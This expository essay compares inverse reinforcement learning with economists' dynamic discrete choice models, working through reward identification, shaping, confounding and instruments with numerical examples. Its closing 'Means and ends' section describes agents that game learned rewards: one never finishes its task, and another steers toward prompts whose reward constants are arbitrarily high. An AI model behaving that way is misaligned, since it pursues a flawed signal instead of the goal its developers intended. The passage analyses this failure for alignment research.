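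Economists and machine-learning researchers independently developed methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare these methods in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Dynamic discrete choice applies random utility to people who look ahead. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, often so that a machine can pursue the same reward. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

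### One model with two interpretations

Let x be the situation a person is in, and a an action. The immediate reward is r(x, a), and V(x) is the value of being in situation x with all later choices still to come. The long-run value of an action is then

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ E[V(x′) | x, a]

where x′ is the next situation and γ, the discount factor, measures how much the future counts.

In the economists' version, the person sees a random shock for each action, adds it to Q, and takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, this gives the logit formula with long-run values in place of utilities:

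P(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(x, b))

V(x) = log Σ_b exp(Q(x, b))

The usual machine-learning version replaces the shocks with a bonus for unpredictability, equal to the entropy of the choice probabilities, −Σ P log P. Maximising reward plus this bonus gives the same two formulas, so choice data can't distinguish the two versions. The entropy bonus equals the average shock of the chosen action. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' interpretation because it is unclear why anybody should care about entropy for its own sake.

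In an invented example, a programmer first chooses whether to write tests, which is worth −1, or skip them, which is worth 0. The programmer then releases the code or holds it back. Releasing tested code is worth 2, and every other choice at this step is worth 0. With γ equal to 1, V is log(e² + 1) = 2.13 for tested code and log 2 = 0.69 for untested code. Writing tests therefore has a long-run value of −1 + 2.13 = 1.13, against 0.69 for skipping them, so 61% of programmers write tests even though they all dislike it.

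Some logit models of sequential choice are not equivalent to these two. Rawat and Rust point out that an early Bayesian method used the logit formula but calculated long-run values as if people would always take the best action later. In the example, the method would value tested code at 2 and untested code at 0, and would predict that 73% of programmers write tests.

### From choice probabilities to long-run values

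The denominator of the logit formula is exp(V(x)), so taking logs gives

log P(a | x) = Q(x, a) − V(x)

Subtracting the same equation for another action, b, removes V:

log P(a | x) − log P(b | x) = Q(x, a) − Q(x, b)

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published this step in 1993. It applies Berry's inversion of market shares to choice probabilities, but it recovers differences in long-run value instead of utility. The log-odds of writing tests are 0.43, and an analyst who mistook this for immediate reward would conclude that programmers enjoy writing tests.

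To separate the immediate reward from the value of later choices, the analyst needs V for tested and untested code. Rearranging the first equation gives V(x) = Q(x, a) − log P(a | x) for any action a. Suppose the analyst knows that holding code back has value 0 and leads to no further choices. Programmers hold back 12% of tested code and 50% of untested code, so V is −log 0.12 = 2.13 for tested code and −log 0.5 = 0.69 for untested code. The difference is 1.43, so the immediate reward for writing tests is 0.43 − 1.43 = −1.

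The method is also faster than earlier estimators, which had to solve the whole decision problem again for every candidate reward. It computes the long-run values from the observed choices instead.

### Why the reward is still undetermined

The calculation relied on holding code back being worth the same whether or not the code has tests. Without some such assumption, many rewards explain the choices equally well. For any function c of the situation, the reward

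r(x, a) + c(x) − γ E[c(x′) | x, a]

leads to the same behaviour as r. The term c(x) is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice in situation x. The last term makes an action that leads to x′ less attractive by γc(x′), but the person gets c(x′) back on arrival. Machine-learning researchers call this change potential-based reward shaping. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that every reward consistent with the behaviour has this form.

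The table gives three rewards that all produce the programmers' choices.

| Choice | Share | Actual reward | Reward that favours tests | Log of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests | 61% | −1 | 0.43 | −0.50 |
| Skip tests | 39% | 0 | 0 | −0.93 |
| Release tested code | 88% | 2 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Hold back tested code | 12% | 0 | −1.43 | −2.13 |
| Release untested code | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
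| Hold back untested code | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |

The last column is the logarithm of each choice probability. Under this reward, V is zero everywhere because the probabilities in each situation add up to one, so the future adds nothing to the value of any choice.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this reward is good enough for comparing policies, as long as the consequences of actions and the discount factor stay the same. For example, under all three rewards, the value of always writing tests and releasing the code is 1 higher than the value of always skipping tests and releasing it. The analyst can also predict what programmers will do if some actions become unavailable. If the company forbids the release of untested code, all three rewards imply that 76% of programmers will write tests.

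The predictions differ once actions have new consequences. Suppose a tool starts to test all code automatically, so that writing tests by hand achieves nothing. Under the actual reward, 27% of programmers would still write them, while under the other two the share would remain 61%.

Rawat and Rust describe a simulated version of this failure. Researchers trained a four-legged robot by a method whose implied reward depends on how the robot's body works. When they disabled two of its legs, it failed completely. Another robot, trained by a method that estimates the reward and the shaping term separately, learned to crawl. The proof that the second method recovers the true reward requires that each action has only one possible outcome and that the reward depends only on the situation, not on the action taken. It therefore would not cover a dislike of writing tests.

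### Normalisations and new environments

The usual solution is to assume the reward for one action in every situation. Hotz and Miller, and Kang and colleagues in a 2025 result cited by Rawat and Rust, show that this determines all the other rewards if the analyst also knows the discount factor and what people expect their actions to lead to. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the condition, showing that knowing the average reward of some reference policy in each situation is enough. Those averages might come from a separate data set that includes rewards.

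Setting the outside option's utility to zero in a static market only chooses a starting point for utility, but setting an action's reward to zero in every situation assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the situation. For instance, it assumes that holding back finished, tested code is no more frustrating than holding back untested code. If programmers do find it more frustrating, by 1 unit, the actual reward for writing tests is 0 and the analyst's estimate of −1 is wrong, though the model still fits the choices perfectly.

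Some settings have a natural anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction one episode at a time, in which the researchers set the reward for giving up the story to zero, both when the reader quits and afterwards. It is harder to think of an equivalent for a programmer in the middle of a project.

Observing people in a second environment can replace the anchor. With the automatic testing tool, both first actions lead to tested code, so the log-odds of writing tests equal the immediate reward difference, −1. Without the tool, the log-odds are 0.43, so having tested code is worth 1.43. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if the consequences of actions differ enough between them.

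Nearly identical environments are of little use, much like weak instruments. If the tool tested only 5% of the skipped code, an error of 0.01 in the new log-odds would change the estimated reward for writing tests by 0.2.

Choices also depend on people's beliefs. The analyst usually assumes that programmers know how much tests help, and Rawat and Rust stress that even methods that never estimate the consequences of actions assume this implicitly. When the reward is obvious, the analyst can infer beliefs instead. In Rawat and Rust's example from professional tennis, economists assumed that servers want to win the game and worked out what the servers believed about each serve.

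### When the demonstrator sees more

The shocks in these models are independent over time and unrelated to the recorded situation, so the models have no counterpart to unobserved quality, ξ. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* adds a confounder in an example of learning to drive from drone footage. The footage shows the cars but not their tail lights. A human driver sees the tail light of the car in front and brakes when it comes on.

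In the example, the driver makes a single decision. The car in front brakes half the time. The driver slows down if it is braking and accelerates if it isn't, which always keeps a good distance. Doing the opposite in either case gives a bad distance.

A learner that copies how often the driver accelerates will accelerate at random half the time and keep a good distance only half the time. Inverse reinforcement learning does no better, even if the learner is given the driver's goal of keeping a good distance. In the footage, the distance was always good, whether the driver accelerated or slowed down, so the learner rates the two actions as equally safe and any policy as matching the driver's performance. But always accelerating would keep a good distance only half the time.

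The learner was right about the reward but wrong about what the actions do, so recording the tail light would have helped, while knowing the driver's values perfectly would not. In a longer task, imitation can sometimes succeed without the missing information if the learner can copy a later action that makes the earlier one irrelevant.

### Instruments for sequences

An instrument can correct the driving error. Suppose the dashboard randomly tells the driver to accelerate or slow down. One time in five, the driver obeys without looking at the car in front, and otherwise reacts to the tail light.

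| Dashboard prompt | Driver accelerates | Driver accelerates and distance is good |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 60% | 50% |
| Slow down | 40% | 40% |

Overall, the distance was good in 90% of cases where the driver accelerated. The instrument's estimate for a policy of always accelerating is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 50%, which is correct.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* extends this idea to long sequences by reweighting the recorded rewards at every step. It assumes, among other things, that the instrument changes behaviour equally often whatever the unobserved confounder is. A sensible driver would violate this assumption by ignoring a prompt to accelerate towards a braking car. If the driver obeyed only when the car in front wasn't braking, the table's first row would be 50% and 50%, and the estimate for always accelerating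 would be 100%, because the prompt would have changed the driver's behaviour only when accelerating was safe.

The method also assumes that, given the recorded situation, unobserved confounders don't depend on their earlier values. A tail light that stays on for several seconds violates this assumption unless the record contains enough to account for it. The method also relies on recorded rewards, so an analyst who wanted to infer the demonstrator's reward could use an instrument only to learn the consequences of actions. The analyst would still need a normalisation or a second environment.

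In *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Dynamic Models* (2023), Steven Berry and Giovanni Compiani allow unobserved factors to persist over time. The current situation is then endogenous, because the same factors influenced the earlier choices that helped create it. For instance, capable programmers may write more tests and also have more code worth releasing. Comparing tested with untested code would then exaggerate what the tests contribute.

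Berry and Compiani use instruments to find every decision rule consistent with the data, then work out which rewards could lead to each rule. This usually gives a set of possible values. To see why, suppose 80% of code has tests in a normal week, and 40% does after the test server fails at random in a way that affects releases through no other route.

| Week | Tested, released | Tested, held back | Untested, released | Untested, held back |
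|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 16% | 6% | 14% |
| After a failure | 36% | 4% | 30% | 30% |

In normal weeks, programmers release 80% of tested code and 30% of untested code. If all code had tests, they would release between 64% and 84% of it, since nobody knows how much of the 20% that lacks tests they would release if it had them. If no code had tests, they would release between 30% and 70%, based on the second row. The ranges overlap, so the data don't establish that tests lead to more releases, and the reward for writing tests is also uncertain. An analyst who assumed that unobserved factors don't persist would get a single number from the same table, but only because of that assumption.

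### How much information would explain the behaviour

When no instrument is available, the analyst can at least ask how much information must be missing from the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and the data set omits blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

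Benac and colleagues assume instead that the doctors know what they are doing, and look for the smallest amount of missing information that would make their decisions nearly optimal. They first fit an ordinary reward to the recorded data and hold it fixed. They then let the reward differ from patient to patient in particular kinds of situation, while penalizing the total size of these adjustments. They use the size that remains to measure how much information is missing.

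They tested the method on simulated navigation tasks, where the demonstrator used hidden facts to decide which way to turn, and on records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care. The accuracies are the proportions of actions the fitted model matched. For navigation, they count only actions at places where the hidden facts mattered.

| Data | Accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after | Size of adjustment |
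|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden fact, two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts, two turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

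The size of the adjustment changes as it should. A second hidden fact roughly doubles it, but a second turn that depends on the same fact does not. In intensive care, adding variables that contain little information about treatment barely changes the adjustment, while adding informative ones cuts it by more than half.

The gains in accuracy are weaker evidence because the method chooses each patient's adjustments after seeing how the doctors treated that patient, so it could also improve the fit for erratic doctors. The adjustments also change the reward, so doctors who had the same information but different priorities would produce a similar result. The size of the adjustments is therefore best read as how much information would have to be missing if the doctors were nearly optimal and shared the same goals. It is most useful for comparing versions of one data set, for example to decide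 which variables are worth recording.

The same approach could apply to human feedback. If raters who judge a coding agent's steps seem inconsistent, a developer could check whether the inconsistency shrinks after accounting for what was on the raters' screens, such as error messages.

### Means and ends

In the programming example, a reward of 0.43 for writing tests explains the choices only because the same reward function subtracts 1.43 from the reward for every action available once the code has tests. An analyst who looks only at the first choice would include the bonus but miss the deduction. A coding agent trained on that bonus could keep writing tests for as long as it was allowed and never release anything.

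Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy study this mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). In their simple example, the mistaken reward confuses means with ends only slightly, yet an agent that optimises it does very badly by the true reward.

A short calculation shows how a slight error can be enough. Suppose an agent can finish a task, which is worth 1 and ends the episode, or spend another step preparing, which is truly worth 0. The discount factor is 0.99. If the learned reward gives each step of preparation 0.02, preparing for ever is worth

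0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

which is more than the 1 for finishing. The agent never finishes, and its true reward is zero. Any error above 0.01 has this effect. With a discount factor of 0.9 the threshold would be 0.1, so small errors are most dangerous for agents that look far ahead.

Reward models fitted to comparisons are open to this error because the comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. If an agent's actions affect which prompt comes next, the agent can increase its reward by steering towards prompts with high constants, and no one could tell from the comparisons that those constants were arbitrary.

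Raters who compare two complete attempts at the same task avoid this problem, since any constant for the task applies equally to both. But each comparison takes longer and gives less information about which steps made the difference. If raters judge single steps instead, the developer needs to know whether they approve of a step for itself or for what they expect it to lead to. If they approve of it for what they expect it to lead to, an agent that adds up the approval for every step will count the expected benefit once for each step towards it, and once more if the benefit arrives.
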